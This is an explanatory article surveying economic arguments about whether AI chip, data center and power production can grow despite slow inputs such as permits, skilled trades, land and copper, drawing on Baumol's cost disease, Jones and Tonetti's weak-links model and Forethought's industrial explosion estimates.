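# Can the production of AI chips, data centers and power grow independently of slow sectors?

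## The production loop and the slow inputs it depends on

Training and running large AI models takes specialized chips, data centers to house them, and a great deal of electricity. The companies that supply these things now get much of their new business from AI, and AI can do some of the research that improves their products. Chips, data centers, power supply and automated research form a production loop, in which each helps produce more of the others. How fast the loop can grow depends partly on outside inputs whose supply grows much more slowly, such as building permits, electricians, land and copper. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these slow inputs limit the loop, and for how long.

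### Once around the loop

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. According to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, TSMC's chip factories, or fabs, produce more than 90 percent of all AI chips. TSMC buys its most advanced printing machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The finished chips go into data centers, where the hyperscalers Amazon, Google and Microsoft host most of the computing. Data centers use enough power to change national forecasts. Sam Straus, writing for the University of Chicago's Sustainability Dialogue, cites a projection by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation that peak winter demand in the United States will rise by 149 gigawatts, or 21.5 percent, between 2024 and 2034, largely because of data centers. One planned site, the Homer City Energy Campus in Pennsylvania, would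 use 4.5 gigawatts, about as much as the city of Philadelphia.

With chips and power in place, AI labs can train models and sell access to them. By Catalyst's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than half of all AI revenue. The labs pay the hyperscalers for computing, the hyperscalers pay Nvidia for chips, Nvidia pays TSMC, and TSMC builds more fabs.

Revenue from customers does not yet cover the full cost of building, though, so each new round also depends on outside lenders. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a projection that data centers will need about $700 billion in funding in 2026, which the hyperscalers' cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably meet. The same projection has the need passing $1.4 trillion in 2030, more than those sources can currently supply. Some of the money also circulates within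 the industry, as when Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. Such deals sustain orders but bring in no revenue from people who use AI.

### Three feedback loops

Money is only one of the ways in which AI helps to produce more AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), separate three feedback loops according to what the AI improves. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

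In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. This needs no new physical infrastructure, because the same chips do more. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Adjusting an already trained model takes less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of fabs can produce better chips. The fabs must still install new equipment and then print a stock of the new chips, which takes many months. The wait depends on the type of improvement. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until ASML has built the machines and the fabs have installed them.

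In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips made by mining and transporting raw materials and by building and running more fabs. This loop has the longest lag because it depends on new fabs, which take years to build. Forethought also expects it to be the last loop that AI automates, because the tasks are so varied and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

This last loop depends most heavily on slow inputs such as mined copper and planning approval, which a better training algorithm doesn't need. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the idea from fabs to industry in general: machines extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build factories, power plants, and more chips to train the AI that controls the robots. They regard human labor as the main bottleneck today. Companies that keep adding machines eventually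 run short of people to operate them, which is why the world's stock of machines has never grown explosively. Robots that could replace nearly all skilled labor would remove that limit.

Forethought tests whether such a loop would speed up or peter out by asking whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. If it does, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design even slightly, output more than doubles. Forethought puts the chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 80 percent, compared with roughly 65 percent for chip technology and 50 percent for software. Forethought calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation, which are one of the most important slow inputs.

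Forethought argues that a feedback loop need not move at the pace of its slowest component. It says AI will speed up the quick parts first, and the resulting progress will shorten delays elsewhere. It also says the slow parts often contribute little, as with basic materials science, which drives less progress than chip design. This second point is a good one about research, where gains from different sources add up and other fields can advance when one stalls. It applies poorly to construction, because a data center that lacks only a transformer cannot run at all.

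### Baumol's cost disease

The economics of fast and slow sectors goes back to Baumol (1967), *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. In one of its examples, a horn quintet plays a half-hour piece, which takes two and a half hours of labor, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to use less. Suppose that factory workers produce 2 percent more per hour each year and their wages rise at the same rate. The factory's goods cost no more to make, because the extra output covers the higher wages. The horn players' wages have to rise too, because they could leave for other jobs, but they play no more music per hour. The concert therefore gets 2 percent more expensive each year, and its cost doubles after 35 years.

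This is Baumol's cost disease: progress in one sector raises costs in another that is standing still. Baumol also worked out what it can do to growth. Let *r* be the yearly growth of productivity in the fast sector, and suppose that people want the products of both sectors in fixed proportions. Workers then have to keep moving into the slow sector, and total output at time *t* grows at the rate

*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)),

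where *K* is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start. The denominator keeps getting bigger, so growth sinks toward zero. With the workforce split evenly (*K* = 1) and *r* at 2 percent, output grows by 1 percent a year at first and by about 0.7 percent after 35 years. Now set *r* at 30 percent, as a stand-in for something like the production loop. Growth starts at 15 percent and is down to about 1.4 percent within ten years. A faster fast sector runs into the slow one sooner.

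That result depends on the fixed proportions. Where buyers can do without the slow sector's product, Baumol expected its output to shrink instead. His example was large stately houses, which had nearly disappeared as they became more expensive to run. People built other kinds of houses, and the economy kept growing.

### What makes an input a bottleneck

Much therefore depends on how easily buyers can switch between inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

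Take electricians working on a building site and electrical modules that arrive from a factory already wired, and suppose that electricians become twice as expensive relative to modules. If the elasticity is 0.5, builders cut their use of electricians relative to modules by only about 29 percent, and their relative spending on electricians goes up by about 41 percent. If it is 2, they cut that use by 75 percent and relative spending halves. At exactly 1, the split in spending stays where it was. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any pair of inputs.)

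When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, an input that gets more expensive also takes a growing share of the budget, and cost disease becomes a problem. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, made this assumption in their model of automation and concluded that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates this with today's desktop computers, which offer 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but haven't made anyone 100 million times more productive.

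A bottleneck is an input whose limited supply holds back total output even when every other input is plentiful. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a stricter long-run definition: a kind of work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without bound, either its quantity or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without bound. Work is "supplementary" if output can keep growing while both stay finite. Restrepo suggests energy production as a likely bottleneck and lists judicial work among the kinds that may be supplementary.

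How much output depends on judicial work differs between a whole economy and a single project. An economy might well grow for a long time with the same number of judges. But if a developer is sued over a data center, a judge can stop the project, and no amount of spare computing can replace the ruling. One approval can still serve a site through several generations of chips, so the loop's need for approvals grows with the number of sites, and more slowly than its computing.

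Elasticities also change. Coey (2025), in an essay on the misuse of cost disease arguments, notes that big productivity gains in one sector create strong incentives to find substitutes for the products of another. Recordings, for example, turned out to be a fairly good replacement for live music. Coey also warns that measured growth can fall toward zero while people get far richer, because the price of a very abundant product collapses and the product counts for less and less in GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise separate physical expansion from GDP. For the production loop, physical quantities such as the number of chips and gigawatts matter most. But physical output can also level off, as it does in Coey's simplest example, where people need houses and code in equal amounts. The loop can keep growing only if it can replace the slow input, use less of it per chip, or get more of it.

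### Which inputs are slow

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects the buildout to be slowed by suppliers of copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear, who will face labor shortages, long waits for grid connections, material bottlenecks and regulatory resistance. More factories could in principle supply these goods, but the factories depend on inputs that are harder to expand.

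- Permits and legal approval take calendar time, some of it set by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in the middle of a pandemic its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine still came almost a month after the trial results.
- Skilled trades include the electricians, welders and pipefitters who put up data centers, fabs and power plants. Training them takes years, and the work is physical and differs from site to site.
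- Land is fixed in total. Developers want the small part of it that has a strong power line, water and neighbors who will put up with a data center.
- Minerals such as copper and rare earths come from mines that take years to open. Extraction may also need more and more work as deposits run down, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

Only the skilled trades fit Baumol's account closely, because electricians have other job offers that builders must match. Land gets more expensive simply because demand grows and supply does not. Price may hardly matter for permits, since a developer who offers to pay double still has to wait out the notice period.

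### What "independent" can mean

People who say that the loop could grow independently of slow sectors may mean different things. Taken literally, the claim is that the loop has complete closure: it makes everything it needs and buys nothing from those sectors. Even strong believers in automation don't expect this, at least at first. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an automated core of mines and factories could outgrow the rest of the economy but would still trade for a few "vitamins" it could not make, such as semiconductors or rare earths. One commenter objects that almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a self-contained core would have to be at least as big as the economy of a large country.

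A looser claim is that the loop can be independent without being self-sufficient. It would still buy slow inputs, but they would barely slow it, either because it needs so little of them or because it can afford whatever they cost.

Another claim is that slow inputs hold the loop back for some years and then stop doing so. The LessWrong essay falls back on this claim in replies to commenters who press the point. By a common rule of thumb, automating a fraction *x* of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *x*), so automating 90 percent gives at most a tenfold gain. On this view, the ceiling applies at first but should stop applying once the automated industries start supplying one another. Long waits for grid connections today would be evidence against the claim that slow inputs barely matter, but would tell us much less about whether those inputs will still limit the loop later.

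Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's large ones to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. There are three main views on how slow inputs affect the production loop. The first is that they hold back its growth, much as Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect weak links to keep the whole economy's acceleration very gradual. The second, which Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, is that the loop can come to supply itself as AI and robots take over the work, until natural resources limit it. The third is that slow inputs delay the loop and make it more expensive but don't cap its growth, because builders can pay more, wait, or find a way around them.

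## The view that slow inputs throttle the loop

People can expect slow inputs to hold the loop back without doubting that AI will keep improving quickly. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has done much to develop the argument, accepts that AI has improved very quickly and will continue to do so. He still expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains. This is because production takes many tasks that can't stand in for one another, and some of them resist automation. Output then stays near the pace of the slowest task, however fast the others become.

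In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones uses the iPhone to show how tasks depend on one another. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell the phone and support its customers, and a failure at any step can destroy much of the value. Economists call this an O-ring structure, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An earlier version of the talk, with the same title, gives ASML's chip-printing machines as another example, and these are part of the production loop.

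The evidence that some tasks resist automation is mostly historical. Jones points out that engineers have been working on self-driving cars for the more than 20 years since the 2005 race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building. Data centers also require electricians, although wiring a new one is simpler than rewiring an old house.

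Automation can also come late even where machines are steadily improving. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that when tasks depend on one another, a firm may have to automate several of them together or automate none. A robot that can lay cable but can't connect it saves little money if an electrician has to be on site anyway.

### How far partial automation can go

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, derives the 1/(1 − *x*) rule of thumb in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, using a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. Suppose that people spend a share *x* of their working time on tasks that AI can take over, and that AI does those tasks *λ* times as fast. A product that used to take one hour of work now takes

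(1 − *x*) + *x*/*λ*

hours. Output per hour rises by a factor of 1 divided by that sum. As *λ* grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *x*). Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the most that a program can gain when only part of it runs faster.

Barak puts cognitive work at 30 percent of GDP or more. Automating 30 percent of the economy could raise output by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain is a little over 3.5 percent a year, which is a lot for a country like the United States, where GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so automating all of it would add about 2 percent to output.

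The cap assumes that each unit of output still needs as much of the remaining work as before, and that the people whose tasks AI has taken over can do that work. If they can't, the limit is much tighter. For example, if every building needs a fixed amount of wiring and programmers can't work as electricians, automating the programmers' work doesn't lead to more buildings. But if builders find ways to use less wiring per building, the gain can exceed the cap.

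*x* also doesn't have to stay fixed. Barak notes that AI could help research too, which would raise productivity in industries that it hasn't automated. Barak roughly estimates that automating about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year could make workers ten times as productive within one or two decades. But productivity would stop growing if either the share of automated tasks or the speed of the machines stopped increasing.

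### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti treat automation as a decades-long process. They build on a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones that brought Baumol's cost disease into the economics of AI. In that model, machines take over a growing share of tasks at an assumed pace, and neither machines nor people get better at any given task. Growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete, because spending shifts toward the few tasks that people still do. Growth can explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

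Jones and Tonetti let machines improve, and they let research speed up automation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, total output *Y* comes from a large set of tasks, with *i* standing for any one of them:

*Y* = *Z* (∫ *α*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) d*i*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)), with *σ* < 1

*Y*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

In the first line, *α*ᵢ is the importance of a task, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *Z* covers all other sources of productivity. The second line gives the output of a single task from *K*ᵢ machines with productivity *a*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ people with productivity *b*ᵢ at that task. This notation is simpler than the paper's. Within a task, machines can fully replace people, and a firm switches as soon as the machines are cheaper.

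Replacing one task with another is much harder. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3, so the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ* is about −2.3. As machines become infinitely good at a task, its term in the sum shrinks to zero, but the terms for all the other tasks don't change. If a task's output falls toward zero, its term becomes far larger than the others, and total output falls too.

From this they work out what happens if some tasks suddenly cost nothing. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

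(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

When *σ* is one half, the formula gives the same cap as Barak's, and infinite software makes the economy 2 percent richer. When *σ* is 0.3, the gain is less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, as a stand-in for cognitive work. Infinite productivity there raises output by just under 20 percent if *σ* is 0.3, but more than triples it if *σ* is 0.75.

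Much therefore depends on *σ*. Jones and Tonetti base their value on estimates of how easily firms replace labor with capital, an elasticity they argue must be at least as high as *σ*. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues puts the average at 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval find between 0.5 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly, as one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else. But these figures come from a 2024 release, before most of the AI buildout, and economy-wide estimates don't measure how well a factory-wired module replaces an electrician.

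### Slow and fast scenarios

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how many of them machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, far below Barak's 9 percent. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs.

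They then estimated that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after that year while the existing machines kept improving. This is good support for the idea that improving the fast tasks alone produces limited economic growth. However, the result relies on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

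Jones and Tonetti simulate two main scenarios for the future. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

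The difference comes from how strongly new ideas feed back, through automation and investment, into the output that funds more research. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They get 0.95 for the slow scenario and 2.06 for the fast one. Weak links slow the explosion because a lower *σ* reduces Φ. But even a Φ of 0.95 would bring growth of 19 percent a year after a very long transition.

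They also vary whether the last few tasks are ever automated. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In the slow scenario, this limit makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. In the fast one, it determines whether growth explodes by mid-century.

The forecasts changed considerably within months. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version had only slow scenarios, in which output in 2040 was 4 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. By May, the fast scenario in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* reached growth of 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a later version of the paper, dates that figure to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2. Growth of 13 percent is more than six times the usual rate,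 so it is hard to describe as throttled. In every version, though, the remaining human tasks delay the growth explosion.

### From GDP to data centers

The argument is strongest for a single site. A finished data center may lack only an operating permit or a crew to connect the power. If its chips cost $10 billion and last five years, each idle month wastes about $170 million, however little the missing item would have cost. The developer would pay electricians many times the normal wage to come from another site, which fits Gans and Goldfarb's finding that automation can raise the value of the tasks that remain.

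Suppose that slow inputs make up 10 percent of the whole loop's costs (an invented figure) and that their supply is fixed, while everything else becomes unlimited. Barak's cap would then let the loop grow to at most 10 times its size, and Jones and Tonetti's formula, with *σ* at 0.3, would let it grow to only about 2.7 times. A loop that doubled every year would reach even the higher limit in little more than three years. After that, it could grow only as fast as its slow inputs did.

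Unlike a whole economy, though, the loop can take inputs from elsewhere, for example by hiring electricians away from housebuilders. It can keep doing this as long as it is fairly small and can outbid other industries. An industry that uses 1 percent of the world's copper can grow tenfold and still need only 10 percent. Formulas for GDP therefore make the limit look closer than it is, at least for inputs that other industries also buy. They are a better guide for inputs that the loop already dominates or can't buy.

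A delay is also different from a limit on growth. If every site has to wait two years for approval and developers can apply well in advance, the whole buildout happens two years later but grows just as fast. Growth slows if the approving office can handle only so many cases, so that the wait gets longer as more sites apply. It also slows if developers can't apply for the next site until the last one has started to earn money.

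People who think slow inputs throttle the loop also argue that part of the economy could not easily grow apart from the rest, because nearly every industry is within a few supply-chain steps of steel, concrete and copper wire. A transformer contains copper and steel, the factory that makes it stands on concrete, and the mine that supplies the copper needs steel trucks. A separate industrial core would have to produce almost all of these staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. The core would then include the slow sectors, so the 1/(1 − *x*) cap would apply to it too.

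This argument is strong against complete closure but weaker as a case that slow inputs will soon hold the loop back, because it is based on the number of links between industries, not on how much flows along them. A chip factory depends on concrete, but the world would have to run very short of concrete before chip output suffered.

AI research is the least physical part of the loop, but it may have bottlenecks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how it could stall if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. Humans would then become the limiting factor, even as productivity rose quickly on the automated tasks.

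### Customers and institutions

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) makes a broader case against explosive growth, meaning growth of 30 percent a year or more. It responds to a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, who argued that such growth is hard to avoid once AI can replace human labor. In models of this kind, output depends only on machines and AI workers, and output can buy more of both. If doubling these inputs at least doubles output, growth never has to slow down. If output falls even slightly short of doubling, diminishing returns eventually set in.

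Hammond thinks new ideas won't make up the shortfall, partly because they are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research productivity halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had allowed for this decline and calculated that new ideas could make up the shortfall even if a 1 percent increase in machines and AI workers raised output by only 0.68 percent. Hammond replies that the estimate behind this calculation probably won't hold when the number of AI researchers is vastly larger. That doubt is reasonable, though it isn't based on a measurement.

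Growth also needs customers. In Hammond's example, a pizzeria gets more efficient as it expands, until people tire of pizza and want hamburgers. If owners of capital spent everything they earned on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, much as developers in China built cities where nobody lived. The production loop already has some of this problem, since customer revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of building. But computing has many more uses than pizza, so demand could grow for a long time.

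Hammond's most relevant point about slow inputs is that current institutions could not handle growth at the speed that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. To get through the regulatory bottlenecks, builders would have to violate property rights on a massive scale, or governments would have to change the rules. Hammond does not estimate how much growth existing institutions could handle, and still expects AI to bring a large but temporary speedup. But the loop does run into regulatory bottlenecks, and better chips do not remove them.

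### When machines can do all essential work

Restrepo rejects the premise that some essential tasks will go on resisting automation. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because the supply of any kind left to people would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would gain by moving some computing onto it. People can keep only supplementary work, which by definition doesn't hold output back. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing.

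Restrepo's argument is a good answer to the claim that human labor must limit GDP forever, but it is circular when applied to the production loop. Restrepo assumes that computing will grow without bound, because it grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and is still extremely far from its physical limits. Whether computing can keep growing is the question in dispute. Restrepo lists energy production and infrastructure maintenance as likely bottlenecks, and computing can't grow without them. The result also concerns the very long run and gives no timeline for the years before it.

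The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work still helps sort slow inputs. Wiring is a bottleneck because more data centers need more of it, but a robot could in principle do it. An AI could draft a permit application and check it against the rules, but an official must by law make the decision.

Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects robots to match a typical human worker by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Low elasticity matters for any input that is scarce and hard to replace, as copper can be, so this account goes too far in treating elasticity as irrelevant once the weak links are no longer human labor. Bayesian Investor does expect weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in things like energy. Robots would remove the limit that Jones and Tonetti worry about most, and the loop would then grow until it reached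 the next limit.

### Aiming research at the bottleneck

Coey criticizes the way Jones and Tonetti model research. In their model, a single stock of ideas raises the productivity of every task in a fixed pattern, and researchers can't choose to work on the bottleneck, where the rewards would be greatest. The owner of $10 billion worth of idle chips, for example, has a strong reason to pay for a faster way to connect the power.

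Coey has other objections to the model. It has no separate category for AI that improves AI. Its main parameters are measured over 40 years or more, and AI may change them, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model also leaves out digital workers, a new kind of labor that could grow much faster than the population. And it treats machines only as replacements for people within each task, though AI often helps a person do the task better.

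These objections date from 11 March 2026, when the 4 percent figure for 2040 was current. Jones and Tonetti added their fast scenario later that month. It partly addresses the complaint that they relied too much on the past, but it keeps the single stock of ideas. Coey proposes extensions but no rival forecast, though other economists have built models with more structure. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in different fields feed one another. Growth can explode in that model despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

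Directed research is Coey's most important point for the production loop, because so many of the loop's slow inputs are engineering problems. Engineers can redesign a transformer to use less copper, or have wiring done in a factory instead of at the building site. They can do much less when a project is waiting for a court ruling or its neighbors' consent.

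## The view that the loop can supply itself

The cap of 1/(1 − *x*) holds only if the industries that AI automates keep needing more from the industries it doesn't. The January 2026 LessWrong essay disputes that they will. It pictures the economy as a graph in which each industry is a point with lines to the industries it buys from. If a group of industries buys mostly from its own members, it can grow while everything outside it stays the same size. For example, steel production can grow tenfold without a tenfold increase in lawsuits.

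### A core of mines and factories

The essay, written by a manufacturing engineer, describes a scenario in which mining and manufacturing are automated together. Machines extract raw materials and turn them into motors, machine tools and other equipment for more mines and factories. This automated core would still employ a few engineers, lawyers and lobbyists. But robots don't get ill or have children, so the core could keep growing even if nobody ever automated hospitals or daycare.

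The core would still buy its "vitamins", the few things it couldn't make, from outside. Suppose the outside supply is fixed at 50 times what the core uses at first (an invented figure). The core would run short during its sixth doubling in size. By then it would have to use fewer vitamins per machine or make its own. The essay predicts that economic pressure will bring this about, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, when factories and farms competed for workers until combine harvesters and other machines let farms manage with fewer people.

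Semiconductors are among the essay's vitamins, which makes the example less useful for AI. A core that makes excavators can put off making chips for years, but the production loop can't because chips are its main product. The example fits the loop's buildings and power plants better than its fabs, which would still depend on ASML's machines.

### Earlier versions

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case long before the AI buildout. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* argues that machines as intelligent as people could transform the economy even more than farming and industry did. Econlib (2008) quotes its forecast that if growth sped up as much as it did in those two transitions, the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every week to month. The evidence for the size of this jump is weak because it comes from only two past transitions.

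Hanson's blog gives a mechanism in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can double the stock of machines within weeks or months, but the number of workers who can run them grows slowly. If factories could make substitutes for workers too, output *Y* would depend only on the stock of capital *K*:

*Y* = *AK*,

where *A* is the yearly output per unit of capital. An economy that reinvests a share *s* of its output then grows at the rate *sA*, minus wear and tear, and this rate doesn't fall as the economy gets bigger. Hanson thinks such an economy could double every month or so.

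Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, applies the idea to chips and energy in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. His "core industrial loop" of energy, mining, computers and manufacturing closely resembles the production loop. A $30,000 AI chip that did work worth $100 an hour would earn back its price in 300 hours. But chips would cost more during a rapid expansion, because their price normally spreads the cost of a fab over several years. TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of only about $70 billion. Shulman thinks the chips would be valuable enough to justify much higher prices. The best solar panels return the energy used to make them in under a year, but doubling their production in a year would take extra energy to build the panel factories.

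### People directed by AI

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how an economy might get to this point in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI uses the recordings to advise each of them in real time. It also plans whole factories and coordinates large projects.

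They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive by catching up with today's top firms.
- The manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs that AI can do.

The product is 12, which they round to 10, and even that is generous. The first two gains overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they have good workers and equipment. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. And in much of the world most people already do manual work, so there are too few office workers to double the number of manual workers.

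A much smaller gain could still help with some slow inputs. Shulman argues on 80,000 Hours that chip companies struggle to expand quickly because they lack trained workers, although plenty of untrained people are available. If AI could guide novices through skilled work, it would partly relieve that shortage before robots could do the work themselves.

### Robots that double every year

In the second stage, robots replace people in physical work. No robot has to build a copy of itself, as long as a set of factories and machines can together reproduce everything in the set. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long such a set would take to reproduce itself with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

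One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would have taken

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This is already much slower than the weeks or months that Hanson assumed. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labor. They expect round-the-clock operation to offset this cost and better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to roughly a year or less.

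The ratio leaves out wear and tear. It also leaves out the mines and power plants that supply manufacturers, which would have to double too. But new factories could start producing before the two years were up, and this compounding alone would shorten the doubling time to about a year and a half. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also counts the suppliers and still gets a doubling roughly every year.

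The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots that quickly, companies would have to build new factories in weeks and recover in months a cost that they normally spread over about ten years. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may be half the cost of a robot.

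Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this method less weight. The robot's work is worth $240,000 only while workers are scarce, and wages could fall as robots multiplied. They also say at one point that the first doublings would probably take a few years, so "about once a year" is a loose figure. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, which makes a two-year doubling for robots more plausible than a one-year one.

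### Why the doublings might speed up

If technology stayed the same, each doubling would take as long as the last. But producers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it, and if robots became twice as easy to make, their number could double in half the time. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and 2 to 10 for energy industries. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five.

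Suppose it is three, and that the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total time stays below

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

If the pattern held exactly, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something must break it before then. It could be a physical limit, or a part of the loop that gets cheaper more slowly than robots do. Davidson and Hadshar call the second possibility a big uncertainty. If the cost of power plants halved only after their number had doubled ten times, or grown about a thousandfold, power could hold back everything else. The estimates also may not apply to an industry that doubles every year, because they come from industries that grew over decades, which gave engineers time to learn from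 mistakes.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things. Small things take less time to build, and small animals reproduce quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. This stage is the most speculative, but the loop could supply itself without it.

### What has to be true

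The loop can supply itself only if machines can do all the necessary physical work. Forethought's doubling times assume they can, since they start from AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies. Its main argument that robots can reach this level is that human bodies prove such abilities are physically possible. That is a good reason to expect such robots eventually, but it doesn't indicate when.

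Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to control machines that do skilled physical work. Binder's evidence is that people have used remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater and perform surgery. This history is good evidence that the hardware can work under competent control, but not that it would be cheap or fast enough on a building site. Binder assumes that such AI will arrive and makes no claim about when.

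Binder also considers the case where some tasks resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. This is the 1/(1 − *x*) cap again, with *x* at 95 percent. Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before the economy reaches the cap. This argument depends partly on AI being good at directing people, because the freed workers would have to be able to do the remaining work.

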